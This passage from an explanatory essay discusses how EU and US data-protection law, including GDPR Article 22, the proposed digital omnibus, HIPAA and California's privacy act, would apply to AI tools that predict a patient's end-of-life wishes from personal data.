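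Old records can also outlast the beliefs they describe. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes a man who had left the Catholic Church and wanted the diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal register. The diocese crossed out his details but left them legible. In October 2026, an adviser to the Court of Justice advised that people in his position may be entitled to erasure unless the Church can show compelling reasons to keep the entry, though the opinion doesn't bind the court. A predictor that found such an entry could badly misjudge what a former believer would want at the end of life.

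### Automated decisions and reasonable inferences

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, with tighter limits when the data is sensitive.

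Letting someone die is a significant effect, but a hospital could say that a doctor always makes the final decision. A 2023 ruling weakens that defence. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, calculated people's chances of repaying a loan, and banks decided whether to lend. The Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If doctors nearly always followed a predictor's percentage, the same argument might apply, although no court has tested it.

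Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that the law protects people much better against the collection of their data than against the conclusions that others draw from it. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for high-risk cases, where an inference is invasive or damaging to someone's reputation, hard to verify, and used for an important decision. Before relying on such an inference, an organisation would have to explain

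- why the data is an acceptable basis for it;
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

A prediction that the stroke patient would refuse a ventilator is clearly a high-risk inference. The proposal would require the hospital to justify using her shopping history at all, however accurate the result, and to publish the tool's error rates before using it. An unconscious patient can't challenge the prediction, so for her the hospital's advance explanation matters far more than the right to object afterwards. The proposal has never become law in this form.

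### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). By late November, the European Parliament hadn't adopted its position, so the rules described above remained in force.

The most disputed change concerns "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets an organisation use personal data without consent. The organisation must show that it has a lawful and specific interest, that it needs the data, and that the person's rights don't outweigh the interest. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) explains that a new article, 88 bis in the governments' draft of 2 October, would recognise that developing and operating AI can count as a legitimate interest. Organisations would still have to meet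 the other two requirements. The blog objects that AI covers far too many activities for lawmakers to approve the interest behind all of them in advance, and that doing so could influence how people assess the other two requirements.

noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the campaign group that Schrems founded, calls the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), noyb thinks that companies would no longer need consent, and that the article would reach decades-old chats and people who have never been an AI company's customers. This may overstate how automatic the permission would be, if the balancing test survives as European Law Blog describes. But the worry about people who aren't customers is justified. "Operation" covers whatever users type into a system, including what they type about others. The dinner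 guests and the patient's friends are in exactly that position. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a statement by the EU's data-protection authorities, considers the article unnecessary because AI developers can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases.

The governments would also allow AI developers to use sensitive data that remains in their systems incidentally. This wouldn't cover a hospital's personalised predictor, which uses health data on purpose. The draft of 2 October also excludes sensitive data that people give to a system already in use.

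Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes another change, which covers data where a code replaces the person's name. The same data could count as personal for the hospital that holds the key, but not for an outside developer with no realistic means of identifying anyone. That seems sensible for a table of blood pressures, but the Reddit experiment suggests that a developer with a good language model may be able to identify someone from ten years of messages, even with the name removed.

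The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission wanted to turn Article 22 from a right concerning automated decisions into a list of situations in which they are allowed. Companies could also have used automated decisions to carry out a contract even where a human could have decided instead. The data-protection authorities wanted automated decisions to remain prohibited in principle. The governments' first draft compromise seems to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

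### How American law differs

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend on who holds the record. HIPAA, the federal health privacy rule, covers the stroke patient's hospital file. It doesn't cover her emails, her purchases or what she told a chatbot, unless a hospital, an insurer or one of their contractors holds them.

Under American law, a daughter who can legally make her mother's medical decisions can generally see the medical records relevant to them. But under a model law that nearly every state has adopted, someone acting under a power of attorney can get the contents of the person's emails from the provider only if the document expressly allows it. A daughter could therefore have the power to refuse a ventilator for her mother but no right to get from the provider the email in which her mother explained why she wouldn't want one.

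California's privacy act addresses inferences more directly than the GDPR's text does. It counts inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences or attitudes as personal information. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even when the business produced them internally. But being able to see an inference doesn't mean being able to forbid it, and the act has broad exceptions for medical information that other laws cover.

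The two systems also treat the dead differently. HIPAA protects medical information for 50 years after a patient dies. The GDPR stops protecting people when they die, but lets each country make its own rules. Denmark extends protection for ten years, and France lets people leave instructions about their data. If the stroke patient dies in a country with no such rule, European data-protection law will no longer restrict, on her behalf, how people use a model trained on her messages, but it will still protect the living friends who wrote to her.
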